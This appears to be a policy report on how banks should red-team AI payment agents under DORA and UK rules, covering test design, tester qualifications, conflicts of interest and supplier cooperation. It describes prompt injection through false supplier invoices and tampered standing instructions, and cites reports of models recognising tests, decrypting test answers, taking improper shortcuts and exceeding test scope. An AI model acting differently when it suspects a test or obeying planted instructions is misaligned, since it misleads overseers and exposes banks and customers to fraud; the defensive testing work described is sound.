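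Testers should spread their tries over many attacks and several goals. Suppose they make 300 tries by sending 30 different invoices ten times each, and none succeeds. If each invoice either nearly always works or nearly never does, the repeats add little evidence about what an attacker could write, and the upper bound on the attack success rate is nearer to 3/30, or 10%, than to 3/300, or 1%. Even the 10% bound assumes that the 30 invoices are a fair sample of what criminals would send. Testers should report how many different attacks they used, how often they tried each one, and how long they had to improve them.

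### How many tries a covert test can hide

Three hundred tries in twelve weeks means 25 a week. At a bank that receives 1,000 invoices a week, one in 40 would be false. Suppose each false invoice has a 1% chance of making an employee suspicious enough to report it. The chance that nobody reports any of the 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%. With ten false invoices, the chance is about 90%. The 1% is invented for illustration, but almost any realistic figure makes hundreds of covert tries impractical.

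This limit is partly realistic, since criminals also risk discovery each time they write. If an employee raises the alarm after the fortieth invoice, the bank learns that its staff can spot an attack, but it learns less about the agent, which might have failed at the sixtieth.

The control team can then freeze the attack until suspicion dies down. The ECB warns that testers often waste the pause by resuming with methods the defenders have already detected. When testing an agent, new wording from the same supplier may not be enough. The testers might need another supplier or another way in, such as a comment on a purchase order.

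After the covert phase, the testers no longer have to limit their attempts to stay hidden, and the European Commission allows the closing purple teaming on live systems. With the defenders watching and the safeguards still in place, the testers could send the live agent several hundred documents in a day. The bank would learn nothing more about whether its staff notice an attack, but it could check whether the live agent fails as often as the copy did.

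### Can the agent tell that it is a test?

A bank keeps a threat-led test secret from its security staff so that they behave normally. Secrecy may not be enough when testing a model, because the model can infer from its input that the situation isn't real.

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were tests. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each commercial developer did best in its family. Scores for agent runs reached 95% in an earlier benchmark that this one builds on.

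One question they used was whether a subtly wrong answer from the model would harm anyone in the real world. An invoice from a supplier with no history, for goods the bank has no use for, might be recognizable as a test by that criterion.

Li and colleagues measured what models can recognise when asked, not whether they notice unprompted or behave differently as a result. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-research test and decrypted the test's answers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's share fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took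 a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative.

Researchers can also suppress the internal signals that accompany test awareness. When Anthropic did this to Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse, according to a passage quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. That could mean the model behaves worse when it thinks it isn't being tested. Anthropic offers another explanation, that wondering about a test is part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would also wonder about this with real users.

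Other studies found little effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested barely changed the answers of open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found only a weak link between detecting a test and acting differently, though it closely examined the change in behaviour in just one model.

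The effect of test awareness may be growing as models improve. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that test awareness shaped a choice in 43% of the audit runs of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. But cheema argues that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse. Without that information, a bank can't correct its own test results for the effect.

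Most of this research is about cheating and harmful requests, so it is only indirect evidence of whether an agent will follow a planted instruction. One mildly reassuring result comes from *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), which tested 15 models with hints that came either from the user or through a tool. In their written reasoning, the models treated the exchange as a test in 2.7% of runs when the hint came from the user, but in only 0.9% when it came through a tool, which is also how a malicious invoice would reach an agent. These figures are minimums, because a model can treat an exchange as a test without writing that down.

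Testing an agent differs from testing staff in a few ways. A warned employee will usually do better than normal, so a warning makes the bank look safer than it is. A model might also do better, or it might take more risks because it infers that nothing real is at stake. Testers can also run a copy of the agent twice from the same starting point, once with a hint that it is a test and once without, which is impossible with an employee who remembers the warning. If the agent obeys planted instructions 2% of the time with the hint and 6% without it, the bank should distrust any result from a test that looks artificial.

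Live testing has an advantage here because the agent is doing real work, with real orders and months of its own notes. Safeguards that the agent can see may undo that advantage, which is another reason to keep the marks on accounts out of supplier records.

Experts sometimes can't agree on what a good result means. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic disagree on why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the institute's tests, with better training and awareness of the test as possible explanations, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In another case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes. A test manager who saw signs of such recognition in an agent's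 logs could reasonably ask testers to repeat the scenario with better disguise.

### How long a result stays valid

DORA normally requires a threat-led test every three years, and the model behind an agent may change many times in between. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a new version ten weeks after the system card for the previous one, and the system card for Opus 5 is dated eight weeks after the one for Opus 4.8. At one version every ten weeks, a model would have about 15 successors before the bank's next test. A bank doesn't have to adopt every new version, but it can't keep using an old one if the supplier withdraws it.

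An upgrade can also bring new weaknesses. Fable 5.1 resists planted instructions better than Opus 5, but Anthropic found that it is somewhat more likely to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. A bank that upgraded could become better protected against commands hidden in invoices but more vulnerable to false claims that the finance director has already approved a payment.

Some findings from a test go out of date sooner than others. The measured rate at which the agent obeys planted text is out of date as soon as the bank replaces the model. The findings about the payee check hold until someone changes the check, while those about staff gradually become less reliable as people leave and habits change. Repeating the whole threat-led test after every update would be far too expensive, so the bank should repeat only the parts that the update affects.

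| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | All earlier attacks on a copy, including those that failed, plus new adaptive ones |
| Rewritten standing instruction | The earlier attacks on a copy |
| New tool, wider permission or higher limit | New scenarios for what the agent can now do |
| New source of outside text, or a new memory | Attacks through that route |
| Changed payee check or approval step | Attacks on the check itself, with the agent assumed to be hijacked |
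| A new attack method reported elsewhere | That method, on a copy |

The third row should sometimes lead to more than a test on a copy. An agent that could only draft payments last year and can now release them is a different target, and the bank should tell its test manager so that the next scope reflects the change. If the agent now supports a critical function, waiting two more years for the next TLPT would be hard to defend. The authority can set a shorter interval, and the annual tests under Article 24 of DORA could cover the smaller changes.

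Small edits are a problem for any list of retesting triggers. A team may adjust an agent's instructions every week, and running the full set of attacks each time would soon become a formality. A reasonable rule is to run a short automatic set after every edit and the full set once a quarter, or sooner if the short set's results change.

A supplier may also update a product without telling the bank. Repeating a fixed set of attacks can help detect such changes, even though it provides weak evidence of safety. Suppose the bank runs the same 300 attacks on a copy of the agent every week, and about six succeed. If 18 succeed one week, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the bank should find out what changed before the agent pays any more invoices. The copy must use the same supplier service as the live agent, or the tests won't detect the change.

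## Who should carry out the tests?

A bank's own engineers can rerun a fixed set of attacks on a copy of an agent every week. A mandated test usually needs outside testers, and the EU and UK rules make it likely that they are experienced and fairly independent. However, no rule requires anyone on the team to have attacked a language model before. For now, the best choice is probably an established red team with an outside AI specialist, as long as someone checks the specialist's business ties more closely than the rules require.

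### The present rules on testers

The European Union's DORA sets five conditions for anyone who carries out a threat-led penetration test (TLPT). Testers must be of the highest suitability and reputation, and have proven expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming. They must hold a certificate from an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct. They must provide independent assurance that they manage the risks of the test soundly, and carry insurance that covers their misconduct and negligence.

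The TLPT standards put numbers on the expertise. For an external team, the European Commission requires:

- five references from earlier penetration tests and red-team tests
- a manager with at least five years' experience of such work
- at least two more testers, each with at least two years' experience
- at least five earlier assignments between them.

The threat intelligence provider always comes from outside the bank. One company may supply both the intelligence and the testers, but it must keep the two teams separate. Otherwise the testers could steer the intelligence team towards scenarios that suit the attacks the testers already know.

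A bank may use its own employees as testers if the authority approves and is satisfied that they have enough resources and no conflict of interest. Under Article 15 of the standards, an internal team needs a lead and at least two other members. All must have worked for the bank, or for its group's technology company, for the previous 12 months. A bank that hires an expert in attacking agents therefore has to wait a year before that person can join the team.

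Under DORA, a bank that uses internal testers must use external ones for every third test. On a three-year cycle, that could leave nine years between external tests. A team that mixes employees with outsiders counts as internal, so if a bank lends one of its AI engineers to an outside red team, the test counts as one of its internal tests. The large banks that the ECB supervises directly may use only external testers.

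The Bank of England requires the intelligence provider and the testers in a CBEST test to be independent companies with CBEST accreditation, which CREST administers, so a firm cannot use its own staff for either role. The testers' day-to-day contacts include a manager whom CREST has certified to run simulated attacks. The Bank's guide calls this certificate Certified Simulated Attack Manager, but according to Cobalt, a security testing company, CREST has renamed it Certified Red Team Manager.

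Few firms qualify as testers. RegTech Analyst's *Prism Infosec joins elite CBEST group to secure UK banks* reports that 16 firms have CBEST accreditation. Testers seem scarce in the EU too. When the three European supervisory authorities (ESAs) consulted on their draft TLPT standards, respondents complained that the requirements for testers were too strict given the shortage of providers. A compulsory AI qualification would further reduce the number of eligible firms.

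### No rule asks for AI skills

The European Commission lists the skills an external red team should have, including reconnaissance, exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw), physical break-ins, social engineering and knowledge of the bank's business. The list does not mention language models. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) is much more detailed, covering even mainframes, Wi-Fi and ways around phishing filters, but its discussion of testers' skills does not mention AI either.

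Some conventional skills carry over. A tester who can talk a clerk into changing a supplier's bank details knows what a plausible supplier sounds like. That should help with an agent, since *FinVault* found that attacks in financial language worked better than purely technical ones. But conventional testers may never have encountered prompt injection, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. They might send one malicious invoice, see nothing happen and move on, without realising that the tenth copy could work. The patient supplier scenario needs rarer knowledge, because the tester has to predict what the agent will save in its notes.

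The experience requirements do little to identify people who can test AI agents. The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, so nobody can yet have five years' experience of it under that name. A three-person team with no experience of agents can meet every numerical requirement in the standards. A young firm that attacks agents every day may struggle to produce the required references. It could argue that its work is red-team testing, a term the standards don't define. That argument would be weak if its staff had only attacked models in a laboratory, because the Commission wants people who can attack a whole organisation.

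An authority can still insist on AI skills under the current wording. The Commission's list is open-ended because it begins with "including", and a team must have an "appropriate level" of knowledge. Under the ECB's guidance, testers should also have deep technical ability in the areas relevant to the bank's systems. If an AI agent is in scope, a test manager can reasonably ask who on the team has attacked one before, and the authority could block the contract if nobody has.

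A bank hires its testers while it is writing the scope, so it may sign a contract before it has found its AI agents. Searching for the agents first would avoid this.

Test managers need some of the same knowledge, because the Commission expects them to advise testers and challenge their proposals. They should know, for example, that a single failed invoice proves little.

### Accreditation for testing AI

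In the summer of 2026 CREST launched two AI accreditations that are easy to confuse. Security Testing of AI covers whether a firm can test a client's AI, and is the relevant one for a bank with agents. The other, which Simpson (2026) announced for CREST on 28 July, covers how a firm uses AI in its own penetration tests.

CREST launched its Security Testing of AI standard on 25 August (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). Assessors look at a provider's expertise, methods, tools and quality controls, and at the evidence behind its conclusions. That evidence matters for agents because a provider's statement that it could not hijack an agent means little unless it also reports the number and variety of its attempts. The standard also covers the whole system around the model, including its instructions, memory, data sources, tools and any other systems its output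 affects. This fits the payments agent well, because most of the controls protecting the bank's money are outside the model.

The accreditation has some limits for a bank that is planning a threat-led test:

- It builds on CREST's accreditation for ordinary penetration testing. CREST has a separate standard for threat-led tests, so a firm could qualify to test AI without ever having run a covert attack on a live bank.
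- It belongs to the company. CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards* explains that individual staff don't need CREST qualifications for their employer to gain accreditation. The people who impressed the assessors may be busy with another client during the bank's test.
- Neither DORA nor the TLPT standards require it.

A bank should also check which accreditation a provider has. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* names ten firms that were accredited for using AI in their own work. This accreditation shows that a firm handles AI responsibly, but it is very little evidence of whether the firm can hijack an agent.

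Individuals can also get training, such as a course on attacking AI that Hack The Box, an online security-training company, developed with Google. The ECB's guidance recommends no particular certificates, but it suggests asking whether an exam includes practical work and is supervised, and whether the certificate expires. Expiry seems especially important for AI testing, because a technique that worked on the models of 2024 may be useless now.

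The guidance also warns against relying on certificates alone. A bank could give each candidate team a small practice agent to attack for an afternoon, then ask how often their best attack worked and how they know. Their explanation of how they know would probably reveal more than the success rate.

### Testers with something else to sell

Companies that sell security products have bought several firms that specialize in attacking AI. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, and F5 bought CalypsoAI. All four acquired firms offered products to protect AI as well as ways to attack it. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes widely used software for attacking AI applications before release.

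Other firms have built both businesses themselves. CrowdStrike's *AI Red Team Services* advertises simulated attacks on a client's AI and exercises in which CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI helps the defenders detect attacks.

Security companies have long sold both security testing and defensive products, and a firm that builds filters may well know best how to get past them. But a tester that sells a filter has a reason to emphasise attacks that the filter would have stopped. It might say less about a weekly cap on payments to each supplier, which costs the bank almost nothing. If the bank already uses the tester's filter, the tester has the opposite incentive and may not try very hard to beat it.

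The existing rules cover part of this. The Commission bars testers who work for a threat intelligence provider while that provider is defending the bank or one of the technology suppliers in the test. The ECB's guidance extends the ban to any provider that does such work. Defending here means tasks such as security monitoring and incident management, so a company that only sells the bank a filter, which the bank's own staff operate, might not count.

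The guidance also has a broader definition, under which the European Central Bank sees a conflict of interest when "secondary interests" from current or earlier services could unduly influence a provider's judgement. This covers services to the bank and to any technology supplier involved in the test. The definition would apply to the filter seller, and could also apply to a firm that a model developer pays to attack its models, if the bank's agent runs on one of them. The bank could hire a firm with such a history only if both the bank and the firm could demonstrate that the conflict had ended, and the test manager could object.

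That definition doesn't cover two kinds of tie. The first is the prospect of a later sale, because a firm that hopes to sell the bank a filter after the test hasn't yet provided any service. The second is ownership. Only employees of the bank and its own group's technology company count as internal testers, so an outside model developer's employees count as external. On a literal reading, a red team owned by OpenAI could be the external tester of a bank agent built on OpenAI's model. An authority would presumably refuse, citing DORA's requirement that testers be of the highest suitability, but an explicit rule on ownership would be safer.

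Dependence on a developer can be harder to see. A specialist may rely on a developer for early access to new models, or for permission to run attacks that the terms of use would otherwise forbid. This can make the specialist careful about what it publishes, even if the developer never threatens to withdraw access.

The bank could require each provider to disclose its owners, its income from model developers, any special access it has to models, and any AI defences that its group sells. The contract could also bar the testers, for a year or two, from selling the bank a fix. Excluding every provider with such ties would probably leave too few. For example, if half of the 16 CBEST firms had no AI specialist and two of the rest sold AI defences, a UK bank would have six to choose from.

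Flags based on business outcomes reduce the risk from any remaining conflicts of interest, because even a biased tester can't easily dispute whether the payment system released €1,850 to the wrong account. A biased tester can still choose convenient attacks, so the test manager should look hardest at which attacks the testers chose and which they left out.

### When the attacker is also a model

Much of the testing will be partly automated. According to Simpson, CREST found that 69% of penetration testing firms already use AI and that 76% had increased their use in the past year. Systems such as OpenAI's *GPT-Red* can invent attacks and improve them after each failure, which is useful because testing a copy of an agent takes hundreds of attempts.

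An automated attacker can't fill one of the three places on a red team, because the rules on references, CVs and years of experience apply to people. It is a tool, and the human testers remain responsible for what it does to a live system.

Problems can arise when the attacker and the agent run on the same model. It isn't obvious which way the results would be wrong. A model may be good at finding words that persuade a copy of itself, or it may never try the attacks that its training taught it to dismiss. Testers can get some idea of what they are missing by using two attackers from different developers and comparing their results. If one finds *a* kinds of attack that work, the other finds *b*, and *c* kinds appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total number is:

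total ≈ (a × b) ÷ c

Suppose two AI models search for attacks separately, and one finds 12 kinds and the other finds 10. If 8 kinds are on both lists, the estimated total is 15, of which the models have found 14. If only 2 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60, of which they have found 20. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the two searches are independent, but searches by models trained on similar text probably aren't, so the true total is likely to be higher than the estimate. Human testers should also look for attacks, since they are less likely to miss the same ones as the models.

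A commercial model may also refuse to write an attack. If the testers' software records the refusal as a failed attack, the agent will look more robust than it is, so their report should count refusals separately. The attacking model shouldn't judge its own success. Even the two separate judges in Uchibeke's experiment disagreed widely.

Confidentiality may be the most serious difficulty. If the attacking model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives whatever the testers give the model, which could include the test plan, stolen passwords and a list of the bank's weaknesses. DORA requires contracts with external testers to ensure that handling the results doesn't create risks for the bank. If the developer also supplies the bank's agent, its staff could see both sides of the attack, although the test is meant to be secret from suppliers' staff too. The testers can avoid this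 by running a downloadable model on their own machines, but it may be a less capable attacker.

Automation may also weaken the independence gained by changing test providers. The ECB's guidance strongly recommends a new provider for every test, because a different firm brings different methods. If the old and new providers use the same attack software, the bank gets less variety from the change.

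### What AI developers let outsiders see

AI developers have been working out how much an outside evaluator may see and publish. Early in 2026, a researcher from the evaluation group METR spent time inside Anthropic attacking the system that monitors its AI agents. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while a redacted version went to only some of METR's staff (METR, 2026). METR published more detailed findings in May.

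Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a wider pilot in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes access to each developer's most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). The developers decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions.

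Developers made longer-lasting arrangements in the autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares these terms with those for testers under DORA.

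| | METR at Anthropic | Four evaluators at OpenAI | Testers in a DORA test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each | The bank's live systems, within the approved scope |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | Each publishes independently | None without authorisation |
| Limits on what readers see | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Test managers can have sensitive details removed from the reports |

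METR has the strongest position of Anthropic's evaluators, at least on paper, because the others get less access and have narrower rights to publish. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners some supervisors station inside banks, but those examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to make changes, and METR has no such power. In a DORA test, the testers can't publish independently, but the authority receives their report and has to approve the bank's summary of it.

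Publishing test results makes more sense for models than for banks, because thousands of firms may use the same model and benefit from knowing its weaknesses, whereas publicizing one bank's faulty payee check would mostly help criminals. METR's statement about omissions would still be worth copying. A bank that shared an edited summary with other banks could confirm that nothing it removed would change the conclusions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report, METR goes further and tries to mark each conclusion that relies on non-public evidence. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version of the report.

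These evaluators mostly study different questions from those a bank would ask. In July, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reported an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, including pre-release versions, for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. The results could help a bank choose a model, but they can't show whether a supplier's email can change what the bank's agent pays. If a bank wanted to use one of these groups as a tester, the group's work for the developer would again raise the question of a conflict of interest.

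### Choosing between kinds of team

Internal teams know the agent, can read its logs and are available after every update. However, they also know the safeguards and the defenders, may have helped to build the agent, and may hesitate to report a serious flaw in a product that the chief executive has just praised. They are therefore best suited to the repeated tests on a copy. During a covert test, one or two of them can join the control team and follow the agent's progress towards the flags without acting as testers.

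A specialist AI firm has the skills that conventional teams lack. If it doesn't meet the standards' requirements on experience, the bank can hire it only in exceptional circumstances, and has to reduce the resulting risks and record how. The Commission intends this exception for cases where the bank can show that no qualified provider is available, so it would be a poor basis for routine tests. The experience requirements matter because someone who has attacked thousands of simulated agents may never have had to stop an attack that put a real company's payroll at risk.

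Public bodies have no products to sell, and one of them, the UK's AI Security Institute, has tested many leading models and helped to design the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. But it has a limited number of experts and relies largely on developers' cooperation for early access to models. Technical skill doesn't guarantee safe testing, as the institute found when Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of its tests. A public body could probably do more good by training test managers, checking automated attack tools and keeping a private collection of attacks for accredited testers than by running the tests itself. CBEST already draws on a public body in a small way, since the regulator checks whether a firm has signed up for warnings from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

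That leaves a conventional red team with an outside AI specialist. The ECB's guidance makes this fairly easy, because testers can bring in extra people, such as a system specialist or a programmer, after consulting the test manager and the leader of the control team. The extra people need only pass a background check. The specialist could spend a few weeks developing attacks on a copy of the payments agent, and the three qualified testers would then send the ones that worked to the real one. The test still counts as external because the specialist isn't the bank's employee.

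If specialists added this way need only a background check, the rules on conflicts of interest don't clearly apply to them, so an employee of the company that makes the bank's AI filter could join the test. The bank should apply the same conflict rules to these specialists as to the core team.

The guidance also describes these helpers as "not directly involved in the test". That description fits a specialist who prepares invoices beforehand, but it fits less well if the specialist rewrites them overnight because the agent has replied to a supplier. The testers should agree in advance with the test manager on what the specialist may do, since the attestation depends on the team meeting the requirements.

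## How can the companies that supply the models be included?

Most bank agents run on other companies' models and cloud services. A bank can attack the parts it set up itself, but it needs its suppliers' help to test the rest. DORA requires EU banks to include a duty to help with testing in some of their supplier contracts, and it lets several banks test one supplier together.

Banks are becoming more dependent on outside AI. Outside suppliers now provide 53% of UK financial firms' highly material AI systems, up from 35% in 2024, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). 77% of firms reported deep knowledge of the AI they had built themselves, but only 24% reported deep knowledge of the AI they had bought.

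### What a bank can test alone

For the payments agent, the division looks roughly like this:

| Part | Who controls it | What the bank can do without help |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction, notes and data sources | Bank | Read, change and attack them |
| Tools, permissions and approvals | Bank | Attack them, including on the assumption that the model is already hijacked |
| Model | Developer | Send it documents and watch what the agent does |
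| Filters around the model | Developer or cloud company | See only their combined effect with the model |
| Supplier's logs and security staff | Supplier | See whatever the contract provides |
| Shared cloud servers | Cloud company | Test its own accounts on them |

The bank can therefore measure how often its agent obeys a planted instruction without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but it will have more trouble explaining the result. If 300 false invoices fail to mislead the agent, the model may have ignored the planted instruction, or the supplier's filter may have removed it first. The supplier could change the model or the filter next month. Some of Anthropic's filters pass requests to an older model, so the bank may not know which model it tested. The supplier's logs could settle such questions.

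A bank that runs a downloadable model on its own servers controls nearly everything in the table. It also has to do the filtering and monitoring itself, and its model may be easier to hijack.

### Does the bank need permission?

A bank's test of its own agent can look to the model's supplier like an attack on the model. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy barred customers from bypassing its guardrails to get harmful output without prior authorisation, and gave prompt injection as an example. Under OpenAI's October 2025 policy, people who circumvented its safeguards could lose access. Google's generative AI policy prohibited getting around safety filters, but Google could make exceptions, for example for scientific work.

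These clauses seem to be aimed at people who want something dangerous from the model. A bank's lawyer could argue that sending a false invoice to the bank's own agent bypasses the bank's controls and not the supplier's. That may be right, but the question is better settled before a covert test begins. If the supplier's monitoring flagged a run of malicious invoices and suspended the account, the live payments agent would stop and genuine invoices would go unpaid. Getting the supplier's written permission beforehand would avoid this.

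Cloud companies have clearer rules because customers have been testing rented servers for years. By 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google Cloud all let customers run ordinary penetration tests on their own resources without approval, though AWS allowed this only for listed services. AWS required customers to submit a form for review before a covert simulation, and this covered TLPTs, which are covert by definition. Suppliers revise these terms often, so the control team should read the current versions when it assesses the test's risks.

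Asking the supplier for permission could reveal the test. The European Commission partly solves this by letting supplier staff join the control team. The supplier's defenders belong to the blue team and must not know about the test. The bank can agree the test with one or two named people at the supplier, who can also stop a colleague from suspending the account.

### What DORA requires of suppliers

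Article 30 of the EU's DORA requires a bank's contract with a technology supplier to oblige the supplier "to participate and fully cooperate" in the bank's TLPT if the technology supports a critical or important function. This would cover a model that helps release customers' payments but not one that only drafts internal memos.

The obligation binds the supplier through its contract with the bank. If a bank rents a model from a cloud company, its contract is with the cloud company, and the model's developer has no contractual obligation to the bank. DORA requires the contract to state whether the supplier may subcontract such a service and on what conditions. The bank could require, as one of those conditions, that the developer also cooperate in tests.

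Under DORA's testing rules, the bank remains fully responsible for compliance even when the test includes a supplier. If a developer refuses to help, the bank can try to enforce the contract, move to another supplier, or explain the gap to its authority. A large bank may have enough bargaining power to avoid a refusal, but a mid-sized one may have to accept the developer's standard terms.

A supplier might offer a certificate or its latest system card in place of a test. DORA lets the parties agree on "alternative assurance levels" if other clients' rights are affected, but this exception applies to the bank's right to monitor and audit the supplier. The supplier's duty to cooperate in a TLPT is a separate item without that exception.

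The contract must also set precise performance targets and require the supplier to give notice of developments that might materially affect its ability to meet them. For an agent, the bank could set a maximum success rate for an agreed set of attacks and specify that replacing the model counts as such a development. The supplier would then have to tell the bank when it replaces the model, which DORA's general wording may not require.

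### How a pooled test works

An attack on a supplier's own systems could disrupt its other customers, which may include hospitals and retailers as well as banks. For such cases, DORA allows a pooled test, in which several financial institutions test a supplier they share. Under Article 26(4), reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, the bank and the supplier must agree to this in writing. The supplier then hires an outside tester, and one designated institution directs the test.

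Banks can choose a pooled test only if the supplier's participation is reasonably expected to harm the quality or security of its services to customers outside DORA, such as hospitals, or the confidentiality of their data. Recital 60, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, describes this as the only ground for pooling, so banks can't pool tests just to share the cost. If testers only send invoices to one bank's agent, customers outside DORA aren't affected, and an ordinary test is enough. The condition is easier to meet if the testers attack the developer's filters or the accounts of the staff who manage them.

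Suppose five banks in three countries use the same supplier's invoice agent, and one proposes a pooled test. Under the TLPT standards, that bank's authority contacts the authorities of the other four. The authorities assess whether the test is feasible and agree on which bank will direct it. The directing bank's authority normally leads, and the others can observe or assign their own test managers.

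Each control team assesses its own bank's risks, and the directing bank's team also assesses the risks of testing together. Unless the lead authority decides otherwise, all five banks still complete every step, from the initiation documents to the remediation plan. Pooling the test may therefore save them less work than they might expect.

The scenarios must still target the banks' own critical functions, and at least one must include the supplier's underlying systems. Testers could copy the Amazon Q case, in which someone inserted a prompt into the product itself. They would use a stolen login at the supplier to add a line to the agent's standing instruction, telling it to accept new bank details without a check. To protect other customers, the altered version would go only to the five banks, and any payments would go only to marked accounts. The line might cause a payment at two of the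 banks and none at the other three because of differences in the banks' own controls.

Secrecy would be harder to keep. If the supplier and each bank told five people, 30 people would know about the test, besides the testers, the intelligence provider and the authorities. The supplier's role in hiring the tester also creates a conflict of interest, which the directing bank would have to monitor.

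Outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone has run a pooled test yet. The standards forbid testers to disclose results without authorisation, and the test's code name should prevent third parties from identifying it. There has also been little time to complete one, since by the earlier 60-week estimate, a test that began when the standards came into force in July 2025 would have finished around September 2026.

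### Which suppliers regulators oversee

Regulators can also supervise a supplier directly if enough of the financial system depends on it. The EU's three supervisory authorities for finance named the first such suppliers on 18 November 2025, in ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They started from the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts. In the UK, the Treasury chooses these suppliers, usually on the regulators' recommendation.

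| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 19 in November 2025 | Nine by 17 November 2026 |
| Cloud and software companies | Include AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and SAP | AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, from 13 July 2026 |
| Other suppliers | Include Bloomberg, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix and the London Stock Exchange Group's data business | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 |
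| OpenAI or Anthropic | Neither | Neither |

The EU names come from A-Team Insight and PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. The Treasury announced its first four critical third parties in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), and the next five are in Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

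Whether these lists include an AI developer depends on what counts as one. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all build models and sell access to models through their clouds, but the Treasury chose them as cloud and technology providers. UK oversight covers only the systemic services that a company provides to the financial sector, so a model that banks rent through Google Cloud would be covered only if regulators considered that service systemic.

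Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. By mid-November the Treasury had designated big cloud companies but no company that mainly develops AI models. In its April letter, the Bank of England told the committee that an AI supplier could qualify for designation if a failure or disruption of its services would threaten financial stability.

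That criterion suits outages better than manipulation. A model that follows instructions planted in an invoice hasn't failed in the usual sense, because it still answers every request on time. DORA's criteria also start from a "large scale operational failure", but they count reliance through subcontractors, which could bring in a developer whose model banks rent from a cloud company. A supplier can also apply to join the list.

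Once a supplier is on the EU list, its overseer examines areas including outages, security, incident reporting and the testing of systems and controls. UK regulators can require scenario tests, self-assessments and reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. They could use these powers to ask a model supplier what it would do if the same planted sentence began to manipulate AI agents at many banks at once. The UK regulators have also agreed to cooperate with the EU authorities, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*, so a supplier might not have to answer the same question twice.

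Many agent suppliers will probably stay below the threshold for designation. A small company that sells an invoice agent to 30 banks could do a lot of harm if an attacker took it over, but it may never count as critical to the financial system. Bailey warned in July that some important suppliers might not qualify for designation, and said firms had to strengthen their own management of third-party risk as a result.

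### The Shared Responsibility Model

The UK's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group has tried to settle what AI suppliers and financial firms should each protect. In October 2025 its AI taskforce published an AI Shared Responsibility Model, which the Bank describes as an agreed baseline structure for managing security risks between the two. Cloud computing already uses the term "shared responsibility" to mean that the cloud company secures the buildings and servers, while the customer secures the programs and data it puts on them.

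Responsibility for an agent is harder to divide, because several companies may be trying to stop the same attack. The developer trains the model to ignore commands in documents, the company that sells the agent adds a filter, and the bank limits where money can go. Each may put less effort into its own layer because it assumes that another layer will stop the attack. A bank could use the baseline to get specific answers before a test. For the payments agent, the bank needs to know who keeps a record of the text the model received, who announces a change of model, and how quickly the supplier must warn customers about a new attack.

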